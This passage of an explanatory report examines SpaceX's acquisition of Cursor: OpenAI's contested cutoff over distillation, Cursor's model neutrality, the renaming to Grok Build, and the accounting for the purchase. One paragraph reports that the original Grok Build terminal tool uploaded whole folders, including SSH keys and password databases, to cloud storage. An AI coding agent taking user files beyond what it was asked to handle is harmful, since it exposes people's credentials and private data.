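The offer to let developers use their own keys fits both explanations. It gave OpenAI a direct contract with each customer, which Dayaratna thought could make misuse easier to trace and OpenAI's terms easier to enforce. It also let OpenAI keep some of the revenue. But it would not have fully solved the distillation problem, because OpenAI's answers would still have appeared inside an app that SpaceX owned.

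Personal hostility may also have played a part. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and lost in May because the jury found that he had sued too late. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, by Shah and Kalia, reports that he replied to the notice with "I couldn't care less".

### Whether OpenAI ended the contract

Some reports in August and September treated the cutoff as settled. IDC wrote that OpenAI "will end" Cursor's direct access on November 12, and Hart wrote that OpenAI was terminating the contract. OpenAI had contributed to the confusion by saying at the start of its post on X that it was ending the partnership, and clarifying only in the next sentence that November 12 was a proposal.

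OpenAI was more cautious in its longer statements. In its August 28 announcement, it said it intended to end access and referred to a "proposed shutoff date". On its help page, it added that Cursor might choose to end access sooner and that OpenAI would publish the official termination date once both companies had confirmed it.

They never announced one. On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The extension was temporary, but OpenAI did not announce when it would end.

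The new agreement came less than three weeks later, on December 2. OpenAI said it would keep its models in the app, by then called Grok Build, and make its Astra models available to more developers and businesses. The app gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

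OpenAI therefore gave notice that it intended to end the contract, but it did not end Cursor's access. The companies have not disclosed whether they amended the old contract or replaced it.

The notice still led OpenAI to withhold its new models from Cursor for about three months, although Cursor never lost the older ones. In November, Cursor published a comparison of models on its own coding test. It included new models from Anthropic and Google, but the only OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI had already released GPT-6. Developers who wanted the latest OpenAI model during those months had a reason to use Codex.

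According to OpenAI, the December agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited "important technical progress" by the two companies, which suggests that the protections include software as well as legal promises. For example, Cursor could label every answer from an OpenAI model and automatically exclude it from Grok's training data. Neither company has described the measures, so outsiders can't judge how well they would prevent distillation.

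The agreement makes OpenAI's stated reason more believable. If OpenAI had wanted only to help Codex or hurt Musk, it would have had little reason to supply its best models to his company three months later. But SpaceX may also have offered a better price, and without the financial terms it is impossible to tell how much the new protections mattered.

### What the 5% figure measures

About an hour after OpenAI's post, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied on X that OpenAI's models served "about 5% of Cursor user traffic" and that the companies were talking to resolve the matter. The figure made a cutoff look much less serious and appeared in many reports.

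Truell did not define "traffic". It could mean requests, tokens, spending or users, and these measures can give very different percentages. Cursor has reported that the most active 10% of its users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If those users preferred Claude, OpenAI's share of tokens would be much smaller than its share of users.

The percentage also depends on whether the total includes code completion. Suppose Cursor handles 1,000 requests, of which 600 are completions by its own model and 400 are for chat or agents. If OpenAI's models handle 50 of the 400, they serve 5% of all requests but 12.5% of those for which a developer could have chosen them. Tom's Guide changed Truell's phrase to "model traffic", and Hart changed it to "AI traffic", but neither wording makes clear whether completions are included.

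The other 95% included Claude, Google's models, Grok and Cursor's own Composer. Some reports wrongly attributed all of it to Claude, which Truell did not say. Claude's share was probably large, given how much of the early discussion of Cursor's costs concerned Anthropic, but Cursor has not published it.

Truell had an obvious interest in choosing a measure that made OpenAI look unimportant. Still, a 5% share would explain why Cursor could face the deadline fairly calmly. But if the same share of Cursor's roughly 4 million active developers relied on OpenAI's models, about 200,000 people would have been affected.

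A small share of traffic can also produce a lot of training text, since five percent of one trillion tokens is 50 billion. Truell's figure was a good indication of how much Cursor depended on OpenAI, but it did not address OpenAI's concern about distillation.

### Anthropic as supplier, competitor and tenant

Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company planned to increase the computing capacity behind Claude models in Cursor, which generally lets a supplier serve more requests or raise usage limits. As Shah and Kalia reported it, Brown's statement did not cover prices or how long Anthropic would keep supplying Cursor.

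Anthropic kept supplying Cursor with its newest models through at least November. Cursor's comparison that month included Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released on November 9.

Anthropic had some of the same reasons as OpenAI to be wary. Its Claude Code competes with Cursor, and SpaceX could in principle train Grok on Claude's answers as easily as on those of OpenAI's models. Claude probably also served more of Cursor's traffic than OpenAI's models did, so Anthropic would have had more output to protect.

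But Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, the rent is $15 billion a year, nearly four times Cursor's annualized revenue in June. Anthropic needs the computers to train and run Claude, and SpaceX would find it hard to replace a tenant that large. A dispute over Cursor could put the rental agreement at risk.

Dayaratna thought this was a plausible reason for Anthropic's support. His main evidence was that Anthropic had restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Anthropic instead offered Cursor more access, even though a competitor owned it.

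The comparison is limited because the expected buyer in 2025 was OpenAI, which already had leading models, while Grok was still behind when SpaceX bought Cursor. Anthropic may have considered SpaceX a less dangerous competitor. Cursor was also a very large customer, and when OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor, Anthropic had a chance to win the developers who had been using GPT models. Any of these reasons could have been enough without the rental agreement.

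The Windsurf case also shows that OpenAI had reasons beyond its feud with Musk to give notice. Anthropic had done something similar a year earlier, though less formally than OpenAI, which waited for the purchase to close and then used a right in its contract. A company whose coding tool relies on other companies' models should expect those suppliers to reconsider access whenever one of their rivals buys it.

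### Whether Cursor can stay neutral

Cursor already had a conflict of interest before the acquisition, since it kept more of the money when developers chose one of its own Composer models. SpaceX's purchase increased that conflict, because Grok is a much bigger investment than Composer and SpaceX has more reasons to promote it.

SpaceX's plainest reason to prefer that developers use Grok is profit. In Cursor's November comparison, a task cost $2.85 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and $6.88 with Grok 4.7. If Cursor charges developers the published prices, most of the $2.85 goes to Anthropic, while SpaceX keeps what remains of the $6.88 after paying for computing. If the computing costs $3, SpaceX keeps $3.88. The advantage is smaller if SpaceX could have rented the same computers to someone else.

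Grok sessions are also more useful to SpaceX as training data, because it can train on Grok's answers without breaking a supplier's terms. The December agreement restricts what SpaceX can do with answers from OpenAI's models.

Granda warned in April that developers might leave Cursor if SpaceX took away their choice of models. They could move to Claude Code, Codex or Google's Antigravity. Cursor's suppliers also benefit from continuing to sell to it. In *The Power of Defaults*, Palazzolo described how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were courting companies like Cursor, which had gained influence over their model suppliers.

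The choice of models in the app suggests that it is neutral among model providers. When Cursor became Grok Build on November 30, its selection of outside models stayed the same, according to 李 (2026), in *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，将 AI 模型接入 Grok Build*. Two days later the app added the GPT-6 models, and its team said it was committed to offering a variety of third-party models.

Cursor's test results are stronger evidence, because they are unflattering to its owner. The November ranking on CursorBench 4.1 put Grok 4.7 in seventh place, behind four Google models and two from Anthropic. These are some of the results:

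| Rank | Model and effort setting | Company | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Neon, high | Google | 63.7% | $6.54 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.2, high | Anthropic | 56.5% | $10.51 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Anthropic | 50.0% | $2.85 |
| 7 | Grok 4.7, high | SpaceX | 46.0% | $6.88 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | Anthropic | 43.8% | $1.41 |
| 9 | Grok 4.6, high | SpaceX | 41.3% | $4.28 |

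Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.7 for less than half the cost. Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.2 points lower than Grok for about a fifth of the cost, and Cursor warned that such small differences might not be meaningful. Cursor's decision to publish these results suggests that it is not determined to steer its customers toward Grok.

The table also shows why a low price per token can mislead. The average task with Grok 4.7 cost $6.88, which means it used more than 1.1 million tokens even if all of them were billed at the output price of $6 per million. A developer who compared only token prices could choose Grok and end up with a larger bill.

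Neutrality is harder to check in defaults such as Auto, where Cursor chooses the model and most developers will not investigate why. SpaceX could send more of these requests to Grok without removing any models from the menu. Dayaratna reported that Grok 4.6 had gained meaningful adoption in Cursor soon after its release, which he took as a sign that developers considered it good enough for difficult work. Some of that use could also have come from Auto or from prominent placement in the app.

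A harness, the software around a model, can also favor one model over others. SpaceX can train Grok in Cursor's harness and adjust the harness to suit Grok, while other companies' models have to work with the result. Developers would then see Grok perform better in Cursor than elsewhere, and might not realize that the harness accounted for part of the difference. This isn't necessarily unfair to customers, who get a better product, but the models in Cursor would compete on less equal terms.

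The evidence on prices is also limited. Low token prices for Grok and Composer encourage customers to use those models, but they don't break any promise to offer a choice. A surcharge on outside models would be a clearer sign of favoritism, as would a subscription that included generous use of Grok but very little of Claude.

SpaceX can't guarantee a full choice of models in Cursor, because its suppliers decide which models to provide and when. OpenAI's three months without new releases narrowed that choice more than anything SpaceX is known to have done. For now, SpaceX needs those suppliers because their best models score well above Grok on Cursor's test. If Grok catches up, SpaceX will lose less by favoring it, and Anthropic and Google will have more reason to withhold their newest models.

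## Moving the staff into SpaceX and renaming Cursor as Grok Build

SpaceX planned to bring Cursor's staff into its AI division within days of closing, rather than run Cursor as a separate business. On November 30, 2026, it renamed the Cursor app Grok Build. The app kept Cursor's code editor and agent harness. SpaceX also put that harness into its own terminal tool, which had been called Grok Build since May.

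### The August 6 staff meeting

Cursor held an all-hands meeting on Thursday, August 6, eight days before the purchase closed. The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that staff heard the deal could close as soon as the end of the following week and that the Cursor name would probably disappear from new products over the coming months.

Cursor would stop being a separate unit and its employees would join teams across SpaceX's AI division, according to 新智元's *Cursor，即将彻底消失* (2026), a Chinese commentary on The Information's report. Within days of the deal closing, they would move to SpaceX's Slack workspace, internal systems and reporting lines. The change in reporting lines matters most, because a new manager can assign an engineer to a different product.

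Some people had understood in June that Cursor would stay independent. The nearest thing to a commitment was SpaceX's June 16 filing, which said Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary (Associated Press, 2026). This was weak, because a subsidiary can keep its name and contracts while its employees answer to managers at the parent company. Public comments that day from Truell, Cursor's CEO, didn't settle the question either. He said he was "excited to join forces" with SpaceX and thought the companies had "lots to do together" (Combs, 2026).

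Cursor's leaders had valued their independence until then. The State of Brand reported that they turned down two approaches from OpenAI, and that Microsoft considered buying the company but decided not to bid.

Truell had told employees earlier in the year that SpaceX's AI division regarded Cursor's brand and its relationships with business customers as important assets, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition*. At the August meeting, employees asked why their products should carry Grok's name instead of Cursor's. One person familiar with the discussions said the decisions could still change and that SpaceX might pick an entirely new name.

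Truell's earlier statement may have been accurate, since a buyer can value a brand for the customers it attracts and still plan to move them to another brand. But employees could reasonably have taken the statement to mean that the Cursor name was safe.

Antitrust law forbids "gun jumping", which means coordinating too closely before a merger closes. Musk cited this when he declined to discuss plans for the combined products on SpaceX's earnings call the week of the meeting. Cursor's managers could describe the new organization on August 6, but SpaceX's managers could not start directing Cursor's staff until August 14. The joint model training could go ahead earlier because the companies had agreed to it in April as separate businesses.

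### Cursor's people in the AI division

Ehsan (2026) reported in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that Truell, Cursor's former chief executive, is now senior vice president of AI software in SpaceX's AI division. His new title suggests that he is responsible for more than a code editor. Less is public about the new roles of Sualeh Asif and Aman Sanger, the other two founders who were still at the company.

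On the day of closing, Cursor wrote on X that its staff would "join the SpaceXAI team" to improve Grok. The post, reproduced by the technology site tbreak, listed Grok Build, Grok Bot, Grok API and Cursor as products they would work on. In its longer statement for customers, Cursor stressed continuity, writing of "keeping the work familiar", and did not mention Truell's new position or a change of name.

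SpaceX had an obvious use for Cursor's staff elsewhere in the division, since they knew how to train coding models and sell a coding tool to large companies. All the researchers who started xAI with Musk had left, and the division had few business customers. 新智元 put Grok's adoption among businesses at 7% in March and said Cursor had 50,000 business customers.

The Grok teams would have gained much less if SpaceX had left Cursor's staff in a separate unit. But a small company's speed and focus are hard to preserve once its engineers are split among several larger teams, and 新智元 attributed Cursor's rise to both, along with its neutrality among models.

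Cursor said it had more than 300 employees when it announced its November 2025 funding round, and it probably had many more by August. Neither company appears to have published how many employees moved to SpaceX or how many have since left, so it is not yet clear whether SpaceX has retained them better than xAI retained its founders.

Customer support is the clearest example of the two organizations merging. On September 22, less than six weeks after the deal closed, SpaceX's AI division, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, described a single support operation for its own products and Cursor's. It had rebuilt the operation around Grok Bot, its general-purpose agent, and wrote that the team now covered many more products "without adding headcount". SpaceX was advertising Grok Bot in that account and did not make clear whether the division had cut any support jobs.

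### What employees lose by leaving

Employees have a strong financial reason to stay, because anyone who resigns generally loses the awards that have not yet vested.

An engineer with 1,000 unvested Anysphere units when the deal closed would now have about 9,714 SpaceX units, based on the exchange rate Ehsan gave of 9.7142 SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share. If they vest in eight equal quarterly installments, each installment would be about 1,214 shares, worth about $167,000 before tax at the November 30 closing price of $137.92. An engineer who left after two installments would lose the other six, worth about $1 million at the same price.

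By Ehsan's figures, $23.4 billion in equity awards depends on employees continuing to work. Split equally among 1,000 people, that would be $23.4 million each, though the founders and early employees surely hold far more than recent hires.

The restricted stock units and options that SpaceX converted in August explain less than half of the total. At $140 a share they were worth about $10 billion, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise the options. Most of the remaining $13 billion is probably restricted shares. Buyers often ask founders to accept restrictions on part of their stock, and the three founders still at Cursor together held about $8 billion, by the Forbes estimate, so restrictions on their shares could account for much of the remainder. This is a guess based on the totals, and new grants to staff may also explain part of it.

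These awards keep people only for a while, because each installment that vests reduces what an employee gives up by leaving. A competitor can also replace the lost awards with its own, and OpenAI and Anthropic have the money and the motive to do so. The awards are also less effective at retaining staff when SpaceX's share price falls, although a unit, unlike an option, is worth something at any price above zero.

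### Sand becomes Grok Bot

The first Cursor product to take the Grok name was a general-purpose agent, code-named Sand internally, that had never publicly carried the Cursor name. The Information reported after the staff meeting that it could be released as Grok Bot. SpaceX's AI division launched Grok Bot on August 11, five days after the meeting and three days before SpaceX completed the acquisition.

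The launch announcement did not mention Sand, but the connection is almost certain because Cursor, in its closing statement, linked its phrase about AI teammates to the Grok Bot page on the AI division's website.

Grok Bot is for general office work. A customer gives each bot its own cloud computer and access to the apps it needs, and the bot keeps working unattended. In the online shop example, a bot could follow incoming support messages in November and notice a sudden rise in complaints from New York that discount codes had expired at 11 p.m. It could group the complaints, alert a developer and draft replies for someone to approve. SpaceXSI described a similar pair of bots in October. One detects unusual rises in support tickets before the company's internal alerts go off, and the other clears the related backlog after a person approves the batch.

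Cursor's customers gave SpaceX a ready market for Grok Bot. On August 26, SpaceX added it to the Cursor Pro plan, every Cursor Teams plan, and SuperGrok, a paid plan for the Grok chatbot. A week later, SpaceX offered companies with Cursor or Grok enterprise contracts two weeks of free use and let them invite colleagues who had no Cursor account. It released version 1.0 on November 11, with bots that can start work without a request.

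Most of SpaceX's published evidence that Grok Bot is useful comes from its own internal use. In one test, the AI division gave the agent access to its contracts and vendor spending, and the agent found more than $100,000 in direct savings. That amount would be significant for a small company but is trivial for SpaceX.

The Information reported in August that Cursor had no plans to change the existing app's name immediately. SpaceX kept selling it as Cursor for another three and a half months. On October 12, the company introduced a subscription that combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium, the paid version of the social network.

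### The renaming on November 30

SpaceX announced the change in a post on X that began "Today, Cursor becomes Grok Build". xAI had already used the name in May, when *Introducing Grok Build* presented a terminal coding agent as an early test version for subscribers to SuperGrok and X Premium Plus. Developers could have the agent plan a complex task, then comment on or rewrite the steps before it changed any code.

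After the purchase closed on August 14, SpaceX owned two coding agents that did much the same job. The overlap grew on August 19, when SpaceX brought the original Grok Build to the web and phones, where Cursor's agents already ran.

The November announcement put both under one name. The main changes were:

| Part of the product | Before November 30 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app | Cursor | Grok Build, with the same code editor and the Cursor logo |
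| Terminal tool | Grok Build, with its own harness | Grok Build, with Cursor's harness |
| Calling the agent from Slack, GitHub, Linear or Jira | @Cursor | @Build, required from December 7 |
| Existing command-line and API scripts | Work | Continue to work |
| Plans and prices | Existing plans | No changes announced |
| Legal entity | Anysphere | Anysphere |

The December 7 change affects teams that call the agent from other programs. A support manager at the shop might write in Slack, "@Cursor, discount codes are expiring an hour early in New York", and the agent would start looking for the fault. From that Monday the manager will have to type @Build. The manager should get used to this in a day or two, but the company may also have to find the old name in templates, training material and automatic messages.

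*Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the app kept the Cursor logo, existing agent sessions and the menu of outside models. In the same announcement, SpaceX described the app's core experience as "unchanged" but said it had rewritten the app from scratch.

### What SpaceX rewrote

The two statements are compatible if the rewrite covered only part of the app. The code editor remained, and 凤凰网's *马斯克出手整合AI编程业务* (2026), which summarized the official announcement, described the main part of the upgrade as a complete rewrite of the Agents Window, the screen where developers start, watch and direct their agents.

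The old Agents Window depended on the internal structure of Visual Studio Code, which suits one person editing files in one project. The new window doesn't depend on that structure, and 凤凰网 reported that it can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. Each agent produces a steady stream of text, edits and command results, so a screen showing many agents has to update far more than an ordinary editor does. Switching between long conversations used to take several seconds, and SpaceX says it is now almost instant.

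The new window was still in open beta at the start of December, so anyone could try it before its general release. SpaceX planned to bring it to more users over the following weeks, which meant some customers saw the new name before they got the new software.

The terminal tool kept its interface but now runs on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). It also gained models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. SpaceX had published the code of the original Grok Build harness in July, four months before replacing it.

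SpaceX chose Cursor's harness over its own for both products but kept its own name, which suggests that the harness was an important part of what it bought. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credited this harness with making Cursor popular. With a shared harness, engineers also only have to fix a fault or add a feature once, and SpaceX can train Grok to work with a single set of tools.

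The terminal tool can now import settings from Anthropic's Claude Code and continue earlier sessions from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. If the developer at the shop had spent an afternoon explaining the discount system to Claude Code, they could continue that conversation in Grok Build without explaining it again.

### The claimed speed-up

SpaceX claimed that the rewritten product uses less memory and is 3 to 10 times faster, and that the Agents Window is 3 times more responsive. The tenfold figure presumably applies to particular operations, such as switching between long conversations.

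These are the company's own measurements, and early coverage presented them that way. A useful test would time the same operations in the old and new versions, with the computer, project and number of agents specified. It would also measure memory use, since a program can often run faster by keeping more data in memory. Outside developers can now run such a test because the new window is in open beta.

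Even if the claim is accurate, an agent will not finish its work 3 to 10 times sooner. Suppose fixing the discount codes takes ten minutes, with the app itself taking 30 seconds and the model and the shop's tests taking the rest. Making the app ten times faster cuts its 30 seconds to 3, so the whole job takes 9 minutes and 33 seconds, a saving of less than 5%. The benefit is greater for someone who switches among 40 agents all day, because the app's delays interrupt that person's own work.

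### A rewrite by agents

A small team of SpaceX engineers, product managers and designers did the rewrite by directing several Grok Build agents. They finished in a few weeks, though the company had expected the work to take several months.

This is plausible, and agents are well suited to rewrites. The old program shows an agent what the new one has to do, and the agent can check its work by giving both versions the same input and comparing the results. If the old window lists 40 sessions and the new one lists 39, something is wrong. A team building an entirely new product has no such reference and has to decide what correct behavior is.

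The time saved is harder to judge because it depends on SpaceX's own estimate of how long the project would have taken the slower way, which nobody tried. Software estimates are often wrong by a large factor even without AI. SpaceX also has an interest in the story, since it advertises the tool the company is selling.

A team that writes code this quickly also has more of it to check. Smith (2026) argued in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development. If 100 agents each change 181 lines, the median for a task in Cursor's own test, a team has 18,100 lines to review, which would take about 45 hours at 400 lines an hour. The new window makes it easier to start a hundred agents, but the team still needs automatic tests, agents that review other agents' work, or enough time to review the code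 by hand.

### The case for a single brand

SpaceX had a good reason to stop selling two overlapping coding agents. Once they shared a harness, they differed mostly in appearance, but a new customer would still have had to work out whether to use Cursor's or Grok Build's agent in the terminal, which plan covered each, and which one SpaceX would still support in a year.

The new name also matches SpaceX's other Grok products. 凤凰网 listed Grok for general chat, Grok Build for programming, Grok Bot for office work, Grok API for developers who build on the models, and Grok Origin for agents to store code. A company that buys one of these can guess what the others are. Developers who like the coding tool may also think better of Grok, which SpaceX has spent far more to develop than it ever spent on the Cursor name.

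Using a single name saves engineering effort and explanation, but SpaceX could have saved as much by renaming its terminal tool Cursor. Cursor was the better-known name among professional programmers, and the original Grok Build had existed for only six months. SpaceX's choice makes sense mainly if it cares more about building up Grok as a whole than about the coding tool alone. Musk made a similar choice when he gave up the name Twitter for X.

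### The case against the Grok name

The main objection is that many developers chose Cursor because it did not favor one company's models. ABI Research, an analyst firm, listed this openness and the Composer models among the things that set Cursor apart from its competitors. 新智元 called the openness the core reason many teams had picked Cursor over GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. An app named after one of the models it offers looks less neutral, and Ehsan warned that developers could read the Grok name as a sign of lock-in.

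Truell also said that the company was "continuing to double down" on the choice of models, but SpaceX already had reasons to favor Grok when it bought Cursor in August. Keeping the old name would have made those reasons easier to forget, and the new one accurately reflected who owned the product. But many buyers don't study ownership. A manager comparing coding tools may never have connected Cursor with Musk, and will certainly connect Grok Build with Grok.

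Grok Build also drew an outcry in July, when users found that running the original terminal tool in a folder could upload everything in that folder to the company's cloud storage. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quoted a user who had run it in a home directory and watched it upload a password database, private documents, photos and SSH keys, which are files that give access to other computers. Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data. The company disabled the feature and, within about a day of the outcry, released the tool's code for anyone to inspect.

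This matters more for a coding tool than for most products because customers have to trust it with their source code. SpaceX has since replaced the harness behind the terminal tool, so the July incident is poor evidence of how the current software behaves. But a security officer who looks up "Grok Build" will find the July incident, which would not have come up under the name "Cursor".

Users had mixed reactions well before the renaming. A post on r/vibecoding, a Reddit forum for people who program mainly by instructing AI, called SpaceX's purchase the craziest move in AI coding so far. The poster thought Cursor's product and SpaceX's computers could make a powerful combination. 新智元, which quoted the post, was more pessimistic. It expected nothing to change for developers at first, but doubted that a company with its own leading model could still convince them that it didn't care which model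 they used. It expected the real test to come six to twelve months later.

A decline in use would be the best evidence that the new name has hurt the product, but usage will be hard to interpret. Two days after the renaming, OpenAI agreed to bring its newest models to the app. That gave some developers a reason to return, which could offset the loss of any developers who left because of the name.

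## Cursor in SpaceX's accounts

Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between August 14, 2026, when the purchase closed, and the end of September, according to 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's filing. That was about 8% of the AI division's revenue for the quarter. Most of the rest came from renting computers to other companies. The purchase also added costs that will reduce SpaceX's reported profits for years, and retiring the Cursor name will probably mean recording some of those costs sooner.

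### Cursor's first 48 days

A buyer counts an acquired company's sales only from the day the deal closes, so SpaceX's results exclude Cursor's sales in July and early August. Cursor's sales averaged about $12.7 million a day over the 48 days from August 14 to September 30. At that pace, Cursor would bring in about $4.6 billion a year.

This calculation treats the 48 days as typical. If sales were rising, the rate at the end of September was higher than $4.6 billion. Usage charges also vary with how much work customers give their agents, and the period included the late-summer holidays. SpaceX added Grok Bot to several Cursor plans on August 26, so some of what those customers pay may now count as Grok Bot revenue.

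The result is about 15% above the $4 billion estimated for June. Cursor's annualized revenue had risen by nearly half between March and June, so growth seems to have slowed over the summer. Part of the apparent slowdown could come from the change of measure, because the June figure was a press estimate, probably based on a single month, while the $608 million is revenue that SpaceX recorded under accounting rules. Cursor's annualized revenue would need to grow another 30% from its August and September average to reach the $6 billion the company had forecast for the end of 2026.

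### The rest of the AI division's revenue

SpaceX reports its AI division as a segment called Super Intelligence, which also includes the social network X. Its revenue nearly tripled in a quarter:

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI division's revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Cursor's part of it | None | $0.61 billion |
| AI division's operating profit or loss | −$1.26 billion | +$0.43 billion |
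| SpaceX's total revenue | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion |
| SpaceX's net profit or loss | −$0.54 billion | +$4.4 billion |

The division's revenue figures come from Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), and its operating results come from ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). Gerut put SpaceX's net loss a year earlier at $5.5 billion, but ABC News put it at $1.05 billion. The $5.5 billion figure is roughly the improvement between the two years, so Gerut probably mistook it for the loss.

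Cursor accounted for about 12% of the division's $5 billion revenue increase over the previous quarter. If SpaceX had owned Cursor for all 92 days of the quarter, Cursor would have brought in nearly $1.2 billion at the same daily rate, or about 14% of the division's revenue.

Computer rental was already the division's main business before the purchase. It brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Anthropic's rent is $3.75 billion a quarter at the full contract rate, about half of the division's revenue from July to September. The division also rents computers to Google and sells Grok subscriptions and advertising on X.

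The rental business is very profitable for now. Dolphin Research's *SpaceX’s Big AI Bet* estimated that SpaceX was charging about three times as much per gigawatt of capacity as its competitors, because computers were scarce. It put the AI division's gross margin at about 57% in the second quarter, before Cursor joined. By April, Cursor had only just stopped losing money on each sale, so each dollar of its revenue was worth much less to SpaceX than a dollar of rent.

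Cursor's revenue may be harder to lose all at once than SpaceX's rental revenue, because it comes from tens of thousands of businesses and many individual developers. Dolphin Research noted that the rental agreements can end on 90 days' notice, although Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reported that Anthropic's runs through May 2029. If a few tenants left, SpaceX could lose billions of dollars in revenue within months.

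Neither source of revenue comes close to covering the division's investment. AI accounted for $15.8 billion of SpaceX's capital spending in the second quarter, according to Patra and Kapadia. Company-wide capital spending rose to $19.6 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, SpaceX spends as much in three days as Cursor brought in during its first 48 days. Gerut reported that analysts expected annual capital spending to grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028.

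### Why the recorded price differs from $60 billion

The $60 billion figure determined how many SpaceX shares Anysphere's holders received. SpaceX has to calculate the price again for its accounts, and two rules can make the result quite different from $60 billion.

The merger agreement used an average share price over seven trading days, but accounting rules use the price on the day the buyer takes control. Patra and Kapadia reported that SpaceX's stock fell 14% after its August results and then recovered, so the average probably included some days when the price was well below its level on the day the deal closed. Each extra dollar per share adds $391 million to the value of the shares SpaceX issued for Anysphere's stock and vested units. At $135 a share instead of the estimated average of $129.16, they would be worth about $2.3 billion more.

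SpaceX can count an employee's award as part of the purchase price only to the extent that the employee earned it before the deal. The rest is pay for future work, which SpaceX records as an expense as the employee does that work. Suppose an engineer received units for four years of service and had completed one year by August 14. A quarter of the units' value counts toward the purchase price, and the other three quarters become an expense over the next three years.

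Ehsan puts the awards that depend on continued employment at $23.4 billion. If all of that is pay for future work, subtracting it from $60 billion leaves a purchase price of about $37 billion. The recorded price would be higher if employees had already earned part of those awards, or if SpaceX's shares were worth more at closing than the average.

### What the price bought

Next, SpaceX has to divide the price among the things it acquired. It values Anysphere's cash, technology, customer relationships and trade name, and subtracts the debts and other obligations it took on. The difference between the price and this net value is goodwill.

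The table shows how this works for an assumed price of $40 billion. The cash and existing liabilities are Anysphere's reported balances before the deal, rounded. The values of the technology, customer relationships and name are assumptions for the example, not SpaceX's figures.

| Item | Amount in the example |
|---|---|
| Cash | $2.7 billion |
| Technology | $5.0 billion |
| Customer relationships | $4.0 billion |
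| Trade name | $1.0 billion |
| Existing liabilities | −$0.6 billion |
| Deferred tax | −$2.1 billion |
| Goodwill | $30.0 billion |
| Purchase price | $40.0 billion |

The companies designed the merger to be tax-free for shareholders, so SpaceX generally keeps Anysphere's old tax values for its technology, customer relationships and trade name, and can't deduct their new, higher values. At the 21% federal rate, these $10 billion of assets create a deferred tax liability of about $2.1 billion, which increases goodwill by the same amount.

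Goodwill is likely to be the largest item under any reasonable assumptions. Even if the technology and customer relationships were worth twice as much as in the example, goodwill would be about $23 billion. Goodwill includes the value of Anysphere's staff, because accounting rules don't let a buyer list a trained workforce as a separate asset. Morningstar saw the team that would refine Grok for coding as one of the main things SpaceX was getting.

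Goodwill also covers benefits that the buyer hopes to get by combining the businesses. For Cursor, these include better Grok models and more use of SpaceX's computers. Such benefits are uncertain. After including the purchase, Morningstar raised its best-case estimate of a SpaceX share's value from $154 to $169, but lowered its average across all scenarios from $63 to $62.

The $250 billion xAI merger added no new goodwill to SpaceX's accounts. Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX carried over xAI's existing book values instead of recording its assets at the merger price. The accounts can therefore show far more goodwill for the $60 billion Cursor purchase than for the xAI merger.

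### Retiring the Cursor name

Technology, customer relationships and most trade names lose their value over time, so a company spreads their cost over the years it expects to benefit from them. This is called amortization. If the technology in the example lasts five years, SpaceX records an expense of $1 billion a year for it. Customer relationships that last eight years add $500 million a year, and a name that lasts ten years adds $100 million. The total, $1.6 billion a year, is about a third of Cursor's annual revenue at its August and September pace. SpaceX pays no cash for this expense, because it already handed over the shares in August.

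SpaceX renamed the app Grok Build on November 30, which greatly shortened the useful life of the Cursor name. On a ten-year schedule, SpaceX would have expensed about $29 million of the name's assumed $1 billion value by then. If it expected the name to be useful for one more year, it would expense the remaining $971 million over the following 12 months instead of over the rest of the ten years.

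SpaceX may have accounted for the renaming from the start. On August 6, eight days before the deal closed, Cursor's staff heard that the name would probably disappear from new products, so a ten-year life for the name would have been hard to justify at closing. With a two-year life, the expense in the example would be $500 million a year from the beginning, and the renaming would change little.

The name still had some value at closing, even if SpaceX never intended to keep it. Accounting rules value an asset at what a typical buyer would pay for it, and such a buyer might well have kept selling the product as Cursor. SpaceX also continues to use the logo, and owning the name stops a competitor from using it. Any change from the renaming would first appear in fourth-quarter results, since the third quarter ended two months earlier.

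### When goodwill loses value

Companies listed in the United States don't amortize goodwill. They test it at least once a year and record an impairment, a reduction in its book value, if the business it belongs to is worth less than the accounts show.

If SpaceX tested Cursor by itself, with a book value of $40 billion, and found it was worth only $25 billion, SpaceX would have to reduce goodwill by $15 billion and subtract that amount from its profit. No cash would leave the company, but shareholders would see that the purchase had gone badly.

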